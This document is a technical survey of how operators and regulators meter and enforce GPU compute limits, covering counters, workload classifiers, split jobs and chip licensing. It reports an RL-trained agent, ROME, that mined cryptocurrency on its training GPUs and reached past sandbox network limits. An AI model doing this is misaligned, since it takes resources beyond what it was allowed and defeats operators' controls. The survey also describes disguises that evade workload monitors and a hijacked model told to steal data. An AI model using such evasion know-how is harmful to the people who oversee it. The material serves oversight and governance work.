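Many newer GPUs have a better instrument, a hardware counter that adds up energy use, so software can subtract an earlier total from a later one instead of sampling power. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the counter as its main measure because one-second power averages are too coarse for short bursts of work. The counter includes energy used between samples, though it presumably keeps any sensor error. According to *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), data-centre GPUs have the counter and most workstation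 and consumer models lack it. The Blackwell server cards in that project had one even though nvidia-smi's list of fields indicated otherwise.

Newer chips are not always easier to measure. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) found no energy counters on the GB10, a Blackwell-generation chip for small machines. Software has been able to request instantaneous power on NVIDIA GPUs since driver version 530, but *PowerSensor3* (2025) found that the reading updates only about ten times per second. Yang and colleagues tested no chips newer than the Hopper generation, so their results don't show whether the 75-millisecond gap persists on the B200.

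*Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reports power for B200 and B300 servers from one GPU in eight and assumes that the other seven draw about the same. That is reasonable for a benchmark that divides its work evenly, but a meter used to enforce a limit has to read every GPU because a tenant's jobs may load them unevenly.

### Several workloads on one GPU

If a workload has a GPU to itself, the scheduler's record is enough to identify whose usage the counters show. Erben and colleagues noted that the record is not enough when several processes share a GPU. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* confirms this for time-slicing, warning that DCGM cannot attribute its readings to individual containers.

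Some tools report GPU use per process anyway, and the figure can be wrong. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *Questions on per-process GPU utilization* ran two programs that used 20 and 30 percent of a GPU when each ran alone. When they ran together, NVIDIA's software reported 50 percent for one and 0 for the other. The tests used consumer GPUs, so data-centre models may differ. In another thread, *DCGM-Exporter*, two pods sharing a GB10 each showed the whole chip's 95 percent, for a total of 190 percent. DCGM doesn't support that chip, but the exporter published the numbers with no sign of a problem.

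MIG partitions are easier to meter because DCGM can read their activity separately. An operator should still check which readings reach the monitoring system, since Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* lists utilisation metrics as unavailable for partitioned GPUs. Power is harder to attribute to individual partitions. On AMD GPUs, only the first partition reports power and the others report 0, according to AMD's *List of Available Metrics*. Splitting the total in proportion to utilisation doesn't solve this, because two workloads with similar utilisation can draw different amounts of power, as *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) points out.

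Monitoring tools are starting to report GPU use by process, even when workloads share a GPU. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Release Notes* list per-process metrics for time-sharing and MIG in a release later than February 2026, and Alibaba Cloud's *Introduction to metrics* lists process-level metrics for shared GPUs. Before relying on these figures, an operator can run two workloads of known size side by side and check that the figures match those sizes. It is safer to base a limit on the share of the GPU each workload reserved than on its measured use, provided that something holds the workload to that share.

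### Comparing grants, counters and power

Records from the scheduler, the GPUs and the building's electricity meters are each too unreliable to trust alone, but they fail in different ways. Reconciliation means comparing these records over the same period and explaining any differences.

| Mismatch | Likely causes | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs granted, little activity | Idle reservation, job waiting for data, missing readings | Whether the collector is reporting for those GPUs |
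| Activity on a GPU that nobody was granted | Process left over from an earlier job, work started outside the scheduler, outdated job record | The processes running on that machine |
| Training software reports much more FLOP than the counters | Error in the software's formula | The formula, against the model's design |
| Building draws more power than the machines report | Cooling and other equipment, unmonitored machines, failed sensors | The inventory, against the list of machines reporting |
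| Building draws less power than the machines report | Faulty sensor, different time periods, machines on another meter | Clocks and meter coverage |

Only the second row points directly to use outside the limits, and even that could have an innocent cause, such as a leftover process. Workload classifiers are designed to infer what such activity was for.

The power comparison needs a baseline, because a server draws power for much more than its GPUs. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measures a server's total power and subtracts what the GPUs, processors and memory use, which leaves fans, drives and losses in the power supply. An operator can do the same and watch the remainder for changes. In *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025), estimates of the total based on the GPUs alone had an average error of 28 to 44 percent, depending on the model.

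Facility power readings are also too coarse to reveal a single GPU. In a cluster of 256 GPUs at 700 watts each, the GPUs alone draw about 179 kilowatts. If every sensor were off by 5 percent in the same direction, the error would be about 9 kilowatts, the draw of about 13 GPUs. Random errors would partly cancel, so the real uncertainty may be smaller. Even so, a building's meter is better suited to finding an unlisted rack than an unlisted job. More precise meters on each machine would help, but *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that they need dedicated equipment and don't scale easily to large clusters.

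All of this assumes an honest operator. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with full control of a machine can reset, forge or suppress its GPU counters.

### How large an overshoot can get

Even with a perfect meter, a job keeps using resources between crossing its limit and stopping. The most it can use in that time is

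maximum overshoot = maximum rate × (sampling delay + decision delay + stopping delay)

The sampling delay is the time until a reading that shows the breach reaches the system. The decision delay is the time the system or a person takes to act on it, and the stopping delay is the time until the job releases its GPUs. Suppose these are one, two and five minutes. For a job on 256 GPUs, the overshoot is at most

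256 × 8 ÷ 60 ≈ 34 GPU-hours

With a rate cap of 64 GPUs, the same delays allow an overrun of about 8.5 GPU-hours. A rate cap therefore also makes a cumulative budget more precise.

Slow data makes the overshoot far worse. If the operator learns about usage only from a cloud provider's billing feed that is a day old, 256 GPUs can use

256 × 24 = 6,144 GPU-hours

before the breach even appears. That is more than the whole 5,000 GPU-hour budget of the team in the earlier examples. An operator can't enforce a daily budget with such data.

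The bound holds only if the rate and each delay are maximums. An average sampling delay of one minute doesn't account for a day when the collector falls ten minutes behind. The rate also has to be the highest the workload could reach, since a job that is using eight GPUs when the reading arrives may be able to start 248 more. With a reliable bound, the operator can keep total use within the budget by starting the stop early. If the budget is 5,000 GPU-hours and the bound is 34, the stop has to begin when measured use reaches 4,966.

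If the budget is in GPU-hours, the operator can avoid most of the first two delays. The number of GPUs and the start time determine when the budget will run out, so the scheduler can set a timer in advance. FLOP, energy and money depend on what the job does, so the operator must measure them.

### Choosing a response

The operator can respond in several ways, and some of them don't reduce the quantity that is over its limit.

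| Response | Use after the response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Unchanged until someone acts | Staff time |
| Refuse new work | Running jobs continue | Delay to later jobs |
| Throttle | Fewer operations per hour, same GPU-hours | Slower job |
| Suspend | Almost no arithmetic, but GPU memory stays occupied | GPUs sit idle |
| Checkpoint and stop | Continues until the job has saved its state | Extra minutes of use |
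| Kill | Ends almost at once | Work since the last checkpoint |

Throttling suits a limit on power. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* tested H100 and H200 GPUs under power caps ranging from 200 to 700 watts. But a capped job still uses up a GPU-hour budget at the same rate, and it may need more GPU-hours in total because it runs more slowly. Similarly, other workloads can't use a suspended job's GPUs unless the software moves the job's data off them.

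A checkpoint is a saved copy of a job's state from which it can resume. Suppose the job on 256 GPUs saves one every hour. If the operator kills it at a random moment, it loses half an hour of work on average, or 128 GPU-hours. Giving it five minutes to save first uses about 21 GPU-hours. Killing the job immediately reduces the overshoot but wastes about six times as much compute as it saves.

The program does its own saving, so an uncooperative workload could prolong it indefinitely. The operator can set a deadline, for example by asking the job to save and killing it after five minutes even if it has not finished. The five minutes then count as the stopping delay, and the bound holds even if the program does not cooperate. An immediate kill makes sense when the workload is doing harm or its work has no value to its owner.

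Users also routinely reach their limits. Of the 7,399 jobs that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, 34 percent ended because they reached their requested time limit. Some were interactive sessions or jobs that had saved their state and were expected to stop, but others probably lost work because the user had underestimated the running time. A warning before the limit gives such users a chance to save or ask for more time.

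### False alarms

Staff will learn to ignore a monitoring rule that fires too often, so the threshold matters. In Sheinberg and colleagues' data, about 18 percent of all jobs, some 1,340 in ten days, never used their GPU, and most of these lasted less than a minute. An alert for every idle job would flag all of them. Limiting it to jobs idle for more than eight hours would flag about 44, which accounted for roughly three quarters of the GPU time that idle jobs wasted.

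A rule that compares two readings can raise a false alarm if the readings are defined differently. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) initially assumed that SM utilisation could never exceed GPU utilisation, then found that it sometimes did. An alarm that treated a higher SM reading as evidence of tampering would therefore be wrong.

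A common remedy is to wait for several readings in a row before acting. If readings arrive every 30 seconds, waiting for three rather than one adds a minute to the decision delay, which on 256 GPUs allows another 4.3 GPU-hours of use. The operator can avoid this trade-off by refusing new work after one suspicious reading and killing running work only if later readings confirm the first. Refusing new work is quick and reversible, so it does little damage if the reading was wrong.

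### When the meter fails

A failed meter often looks like one that reads zero. When someone pauses collection to use another profiling tool, DCGM returns blank values for the affected metrics on every GPU that the collector handles. It can also return zeros if the operator requests incompatible metrics too often. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* states that the exporter may not emit every metric the operator selects. The energy counter resets when the driver reloads, so a total can suddenly fall.

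The software described in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* stores each energy figure with its source, and if no source works, it records "none" instead of zero. A metering system for compute limits can follow the same rule and treat missing data as unknown use.

When the meter fails, the operator has to decide whether work may continue. If it continues, the sampling delay in the overshoot formula grows to the length of the outage, and a workload that can disable the meter escapes its limit. If the system stops everything, one faulty collector can end hundreds of healthy jobs, and anyone able to break the collector can disrupt other people's work. NVIDIA requires administrator rights to collect these counters, which prevents ordinary workloads from accessing them, but crashes and configuration errors can still interrupt metering.

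A compromise is to refuse new jobs and let running ones continue while the system charges them for the most they could be using. For a job on 64 H100s with a FLOP budget, the maximum is 8-bit arithmetic at full peak speed:

64 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per hour

If 10²¹ FLOP remain in the budget, the job can run for about 2.2 hours without a working meter before it has to stop. The operator can later add any overcounted FLOP back to the budget if other records establish what the job did. For a limit in GPU-hours, the outage need not matter, because the scheduler still has a record of how many GPUs the job holds and when it got them.

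## Detecting unauthorised use that no single quota shows

Quotas can miss two kinds of unauthorised use. A workload's owner may use its compute allocation for an unapproved purpose, or split a large job among several accounts or providers so that each part stays under its limit.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is an AI agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning. The agent attempted tasks in sandboxes (isolated environments), and training strengthened the behaviour that led to success. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how the agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs provisioned for training, although mining was not part of any task.

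Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptomining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

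A GPU quota would not have revealed the mining. If the team had allocated 64 GPUs to training, the record would have shown 64 before, during and after the mining, and GPU-hours would have risen at the usual rate. Utilisation might even have looked better than normal, since GPUs in this kind of training often sit partly idle while they wait for the slowest attempts to finish.

The report doesn't say how many GPU-hours the mining used, how long it lasted, how much it earned or who would have received the money. It describes limits on each sandbox's network access but doesn't explain why they failed to stop the traffic. The developers call the mining an instrumental side effect of training, meaning that the agent came to do it as a means to something else, but they report no experiment that would rule out other explanations.

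The firewall could catch the mining because it involved outside connections. An operator can also block every connection except those the job needs. Neither measure would reveal a team that trains an unapproved model on data already inside the cluster. To detect that, the operator has to infer the type of work from the machines' activity.

### Recognising a workload from its activity

Workload classification assigns a running job to a category, such as training, inference or scientific simulation, without reading its code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) lists the records that cloud providers could use for this and describes how easily a customer could falsify them.

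| Record | Examples | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, internet addresses | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster activity | Power, network traffic between machines | Only by changing the workload, probably making it slower |
| Activity on each machine | Use of accelerator cores and memory bandwidth | Only by changing the workload, probably making it slower |
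| Code and data | Training program, model settings | Providers don't normally see it |

To build a classifier, researchers record the activity of jobs whose type they already know. They reduce each recording to features, such as average power and how regularly it rises and falls, and a learning algorithm finds the combinations of features that distinguish the types. For a new job, the classifier outputs a type and usually a probability. The operator then has to compare that type with what the job's owner was allowed to do.

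Inference runs data through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, and then updates them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens.

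An often-quoted accuracy of 95 percent for identifying a job's neural network comes from research on MIT's SuperCloud cluster. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran 3,430 jobs and labelled each with the neural network it used, one of 26 variants in ten families. They recorded seven readings per GPU, including power, temperature and memory use. Their best classifier identified the variant 93 percent of the time from one minute of readings in the middle of a job. The first minute was less informative, possibly because many jobs start by loading data similarly. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used a summary of the whole recording instead and identified the variant just over 95 percent of the time.

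Every job in Weiss and colleagues' experiment was deep learning, so the classifier only had to tell one neural network from another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the classifier's accuracy as the accuracy of identifying AI training, which the experiment didn't test. Weiss and colleagues also appear to have divided individual GPU recordings, rather than whole jobs, between training and testing. A job on several GPUs could then be in both sets, which would make the test easier. Heim and colleagues add that researchers who run the jobs themselves use more uniform software and data than real customers do.

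Telling networks apart is still useful because a classifier that separates only training from inference would not notice if a team trained a language model on GPUs granted for training medical imaging models. The SuperCloud data include recordings of U-Net, a network common in medical imaging, and of the language model BERT. However, an operator would need fresh recordings, because these come from older V100 GPUs and from models that were current in 2022.

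### When someone disguises the work

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models, sampling nine standard counters every second. The runs included training, inference, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from the other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy.

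They then spent five rounds designing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. To test it on an unfamiliar disguise, they trained it on all the other types. Average accuracy was 95.2 percent when the disguise's designer had no access to the classifier. When the designer had studied an earlier version, detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent. Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were the easiest to detect, at 99.6 percent or more, partly because of the traffic between GPUs.

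The operator can forge these counters, even though a tenant can't, so a regulator may want its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising a workload that were not in the training data. The classifier detected three of them at least 99 percent of the time, but detected the fourth, light fine-tuning mixed with inference, only 48 to 88 percent of the time.

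Gargiulo and Kulp raised that figure to at least 98 percent by adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when a model updates its parameters. Because they designed the rule for this disguise, the higher figure doesn't show how well the system would handle a new disguise. All four disguises slowed training, by 28 to 69 percent.

A monitor can instead learn only what permitted work looks like and flag everything else, so that nobody has to anticipate how unauthorised work will be disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of this approach on one H200 whose declared work was inference and idling. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference,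 typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson didn't test it against an opponent who adapts to the detector.

This monitor depends on its reference recording of permitted work. In one of Kimpson's tests, the recording left out idling, and the monitor then raised an alarm almost constantly while the GPU was idle. That error is easy to notice. It is more dangerous if prohibited training runs during the recording, because the monitor can then treat it as permitted and later miss it without any sign of a fault. A cloud provider can prevent this by running the reference workloads itself, but a regulator recording on someone else's hardware has to control what runs there during the recording.

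A meter on the building's power supply is easier to install than a probe on every GPU. Large training runs alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and the power draw follows that rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a detector that tracks this rhythm. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector recognised at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. These results need confirming at a real data centre, where other loads with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms.

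In small-scale training, the disguise that worked best against this detector required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. An ordinary quota is therefore more effective alongside such a detector. For example, if a team has a budget of 5,000 GPU-hours and a hidden run would need 2,500 undisguised, the disguised run would need about 4,800 to 9,200, assuming GPU-hours rise in proportion to compute. That would use nearly the whole budget or exceed it.

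### Ten unauthorised jobs in ten thousand

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts when unauthorised jobs are rare. Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs in a month and ten are unauthorised. A classifier with 95 percent sensitivity flags 95 percent of the unauthorised jobs. If its specificity is also 95 percent, it wrongly flags 5 percent of the authorised jobs, producing about 500 false alerts and only nine or ten correct ones.

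True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alerts: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Precision: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 500) ≈ 0.019

The precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 2 percent, so staff would have to investigate about 54 jobs for every unauthorised one they found.

Published precision figures can hide this problem because they depend on the mix of jobs in the test. Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97 percent, but more than 60 percent of their runs were training. At their sensitivity of 98.9 percent and false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, the cluster in the example would get about 10 true alerts and 306 false ones, a precision of 3 percent. A classifier with 95 percent sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.9 percent to reach 50 percent precision on that cluster.

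Continuous monitoring adds to the load of false alarms. Kimpson's test produced one in 8.8 hours. If every GPU produced them at that rate, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 114 an hour, although a single alarm is too little data for a firm estimate.

An operator can improve precision by running the classifier only on large jobs. Heim and colleagues suggest filtering by size first because a frontier training run needs far more hardware than most jobs. If only 200 of the 10,000 jobs pass the filter, and all ten unauthorised jobs are among them, the classifier gives on average 9.5 true alerts and 9.5 false ones.

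A second check on the flagged jobs also helps if it uses different evidence, such as network connections or the customer's stated purpose. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 9 true alerts and 25 false ones remain, a precision of 27 percent. In practice, the two checks will share some errors, since both may flag an unusual but legitimate program.

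At such precision, an alert justifies asking the customer about a job but not killing it. Heim and colleagues propose that providers collect a declaration of what each large job is for, compare it with the classifier's output, and investigate when the classifier is unsure. They warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if false alerts are reported to a regulator.

### One job divided among several accounts

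Filtering by size fails if a customer can make one large job look like several small ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after splitting a bank transaction to stay below a reporting limit. The parts can run one after another, with each account continuing from the partly trained model the previous account saved. They can also run at the same time on different data and combine their results at intervals.

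Splitting a job into parts that run one after another requires little technical change. Running the parts in parallel used to require fast connections between them, but newer training methods need far less communication. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut communication about 500-fold, though only with models of up to a billion parameters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet whose sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A provider that looks for constant traffic between accounts could miss such a job.

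Suppose a provider reviews every account that uses more than 100,000 GPU-hours in a month. A customer divides a job of 360,000 GPU-hours equally among four accounts, so each uses 90,000 and none triggers a review. The provider would find the full 360,000 if it added up use by customer instead of by account, but it is hard to establish that the four accounts belong to the same customer. The clues below are inferred from how such jobs work, and each has innocent explanations.

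| Clue | What may link the accounts | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Verified customer | The same person or company controls them | Independent departments of one organisation |
| Payment | The same card or bank account pays | A reseller or university pays for many users |
| Shared data | One account reads files that another wrote | Two companies working on a joint project |
| Timing | Jobs start together, or one begins as another ends | Office hours, or a change in GPU prices |

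A verified identity is the strongest of these clues because it doesn't depend on how the customer arranges the work. Heim and colleagues recommend verifying the identity of anyone who wants hardware that can train a frontier model. So few customers need such hardware that providers could examine each one closely, as banks do with high-risk clients. This check includes identifying the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the customer. Providers already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, but a customer can falsify many of them.

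Providers can add up a customer's use without access to the customer's code. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. In the example, a warning at half of the 100,000 GPU-hours would come when the four accounts had used 50,000 between them.

### What one provider cannot see

If the customer uses one account at each of four providers, each provider sees one customer using 90,000 GPU-hours. Even perfect identity checks don't reveal the total, because no provider has the other three providers' records. Cloud records also don't cover machines the customer owns. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests a provider might notice how much data a group of machines exchanges with outside addresses, but describes detection as difficult unless providers share information.

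Seferis and Fist think detection is probably feasible if fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and each one verifies its customers and records their hardware use. Providers would also have to report large jobs to one another or to a central body, which they now do only in part. Seferis and Fist expect political agreement between countries to be harder than the technical work.

They also aim to delay a determined developer rather than stop one. They assume a developer wants to finish a model within about 18 months. If avoiding detection extends that to three years or more, they consider the method effective, because other models will have surpassed it by then. This reasoning suits frontier models but not a university that wants to enforce an annual budget, since a job that finishes late has still used the GPUs.

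Sharing records also reduces customers' privacy. A competitor with a list of GPU-hours by customer and date could tell when a company was training a large model and roughly how large it was. Seferis and Fist propose replacing names with identifiers. But adding up one customer's use requires every provider to use the same identifier for that customer, so anyone with the combined records can follow the customer from provider to provider. Because few companies run jobs of this size, the amount of compute alone may reveal which company it is.

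Providers could expose fewer customer records by reporting only large totals, but split workloads could then go undetected again. If they report only customers who use more than 100,000 GPU-hours a month, the central body receives no record of the four parts in the example. A threshold of 50,000 would catch all four, but it would also expose the records of many more legitimate customers.

Classifying workloads can itself compromise privacy. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the counters don't reveal a model's parameters or training data. But Tang and colleagues used similar readings to identify which of 26 neural networks a job was running, and a company may regard its choice of network as a trade secret. A provider can reduce the risk by keeping the detailed readings to itself and sharing only the resulting category.

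### Stolen access to models

Per-customer totals of use are wrong when someone else is using the customer's account. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reported on an investigation in which the security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack tool took it for a real model and sent it their full instructions.

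The attackers instructed the model to find new targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The hijacked model's owner would have paid for the computing, and the attackers would have stayed anonymous and avoided the account bans that model providers impose for abuse.

The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. Because the requests went to a decoy, their number doesn't measure how much compute attackers obtained from real victims.

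A spending limit restricts the loss from a stolen key but may not reveal the theft. If a company normally spends $300 a day and has a limit of $1,000, a thief can spend $700 a day without exceeding it. The company can give each application its own key and a budget close to its normal use, so a thief has less to spend and is more likely to hit the limit. It can also look for requests that don't fit the application. The request Symantec captured contained about 74 tool definitions, some for scanning the internet, and would stand out in the logs of a customer service assistant.

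When a company runs a model on its own GPUs and the server accepts requests without a key, nothing ties a request to a customer. Requests from strangers also don't change how many GPUs count against the quota, so the company may notice only that its GPUs are busier. It can prevent this by requiring a key for every request and keeping the server off the public internet.

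## Limits built into chips and checks that bind the owner of the hardware

The owner of the machines can falsify almost every record described so far, because the owner controls the software that reads and stores it. The owner can also leave a machine out of the records. As Monfared and colleagues point out, even an H100 has no sealed log of its use, and after a sale the manufacturer can't see what the buyer does with the chip. A limit that binds the owner has to rely on hardware the owner can't change, or can't change without leaving traces.

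### Laws that rely on reported figures

The EU AI Act normally requires a provider whose model exceeds its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but the provider itself reports the compute figure. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported compute, and none has set up an independent technical way to check it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the US rule, an executive order that required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A later order revoked it in January 2025.

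At 40 percent utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP take about 7 million H100 GPU-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 H100s. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a developer with its own data centre could understate such a run. The developer could claim that 80 percent of the facility serves users and 20 percent trains models, when the whole facility is training one model. After 29 days it would report 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, well below the threshold. The chips' operation counters could all be correct, because the false claim is about how the operations were used. A regulator therefore needs more than a total for each chip to enforce a limit on each model.

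Within one country, a regulator can ask a cloud provider to check such claims. Petrie and Aarne note that there may be no company or agency that every party to an international agreement trusts with such access. O'Gara and colleagues describe a likely result in which each side suspects the other of breaking the rules and speeds up to avoid falling behind. Hardware that both sides can check might reduce that suspicion.

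### An allowance that counts down inside the chip

One proposal makes a chip work like a prepaid meter. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that needs only new firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. A regulator issues a licence, a small file that states a number of clock cycles, the chip it applies to and a serial number. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip can check the signature but can't produce one. The chip then uses the licence in five steps:

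1. When it starts up or its allowance runs out, it looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks the signature and confirms that the licence is for this chip.
3. It rejects the licence if the serial number is no higher than that of one it has already used, or if the allowance makes no sense, such as a negative number.
4. It adds the licensed cycles to its remaining allowance.
5. It subtracts cycles as it runs, and stops when none are left.

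The licence can arrive on a memory stick, so the chip never needs an internet connection. This method is called offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that a licence could also cover a set number of operations or memory transfers, and that a chip without one could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. In a version Ansari describes, the chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance.

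A limit on clock cycles effectively limits running time. At 1,830 megahertz, an H100 goes through about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ cycles in 72 hours. Like GPU-hours, cycles convert only loosely to FLOP. Petrie and Aarne add that an owner could secretly leave chips idle and save the unused allowances for a larger run later. They suggest usage reports as a remedy. Expiry dates on the allowances would also help, but the chip would then need a clock that the owner can't set.

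*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that such licences be issued by a national regulator or treaty body, which could then pause AI development by refusing renewals, even on chips that developers already own. The speed of the pause depends on how much allowance the chips still hold. If 10,000 H100s have each just received a three-month allowance, they can run for 21.6 million GPU-hours before they stop. At 40 percent utilisation, that is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold. With one-day licences, the figure is about 3.4 × 10²³. Shorter licences make the limit much tighter, but the operator has to keep installing new ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering them through data diodes, one-way links that let licences in but none of the owner's data out.

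Firmware is the quickest way to add licensing, but it offers limited protection against an owner with physical access. Modern chips run only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne warn that physical interference during start-up can make the signature check pass when it should fail. Chips can defend against this by repeating important steps and comparing the results, but not all do.

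*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the licence check into the chip's circuits, in thousands of separate security blocks. Ansari explains that each block controls a piece of logic the chip needs, checks licences independently and keeps its own allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops that logic, and the resulting errors make the chip useless. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks to keep one chip running.

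Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would add

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent

This supports the claim that the blocks would be small, although their share of transistors only approximates their share of area, because some circuits are packed more densely. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to hide their secret calculations and detect interference, and the published design leaves little room for it. But even if each block were ten times larger, the total would be 5 percent, so size is a smaller problem than security. The blocks are spread across the chip with no common shell to protect them.

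### Counting the operations behind a model

Licences limit how much each chip does, so they can cap an owner's total compute, but they don't show whether 10,000 chips trained one model or a hundred. Petrie and Aarne's design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would trace the work across chips. A small guarantee processor monitors each AI chip or group of chips, and a secure enclosure around both shows signs of damage if someone opens it. In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so the hardware provides complete mediation.

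The guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate count for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. Petrie and Aarne describe four steps:

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again to erase its memory, and its guarantee processor opens a new session with a count of zero.
2. As the chip works, the guarantee processor raises the count for that session.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log.
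4. The receiving processor adds any sessions it doesn't yet list. For those it does, it keeps the higher count.

Logging each chip's operations separately prevents double-counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the messages carried only totals, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With the full log, A receives the entries A = 2,000 and B = 1,000. It already has its own 2,000, so it adds only B's entry and gets the correct total of 3,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the log takes up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes such chips exchange.

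A developer could still hide earlier training by saving a partly trained model and loading it later as ordinary outside data. FlexHEG would record a fingerprint of everything that enters the cluster, and the chips could not use outside data until an auditor confirmed its origin or a waiting period ended. If the hardware allowed runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP and imposed a three-month wait, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten runs in a row, and the nine waits between them would add more than two years.

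The resulting count doesn't quite match the EU's legal total. It includes everything a chip did before sending its data, even evaluations, which the European Commission excludes. FlexHEG might also miss work that the Commission counts, because a chip that sends no data adds nothing to the other chips' logs. This could happen if the chip generated only training samples that the developer threw away.

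The log also requires each guarantee processor to have a count of the operations its chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking that count from the chip's performance counters, the programs it runs or its power draw. Any measurement error carries over into the total, and NVIDIA's counter-based estimates were typically off by about a quarter for a single job. In a more demanding version, developers would declare every operation, and the guarantee processor would recalculate random samples to check that the chip did what the developer declared.

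The guarantee processors also have to encrypt the traffic between chips, or an owner could alter the logs in transit. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic to the wider network would take computation equal to about 0.5 percent of the chip's capacity, compared with about 3 percent for its fast links to neighbouring GPUs and 11 percent for its memory traffic. They favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, partly because other companies can replace the card without redesigning the GPU.

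### Signed readings from existing counters

The cheapest design reuses counters that GPUs already have. The H100 counts operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips, according to a RAND analysis that Ansari cites. A manufacturer could add logic that stops the chip when a counter reaches a licensed maximum, and have the chip sign each reading with a secret key. The regulator would send a new random number for the chip to include in each signed reading, so that the owner couldn't resubmit an old one.

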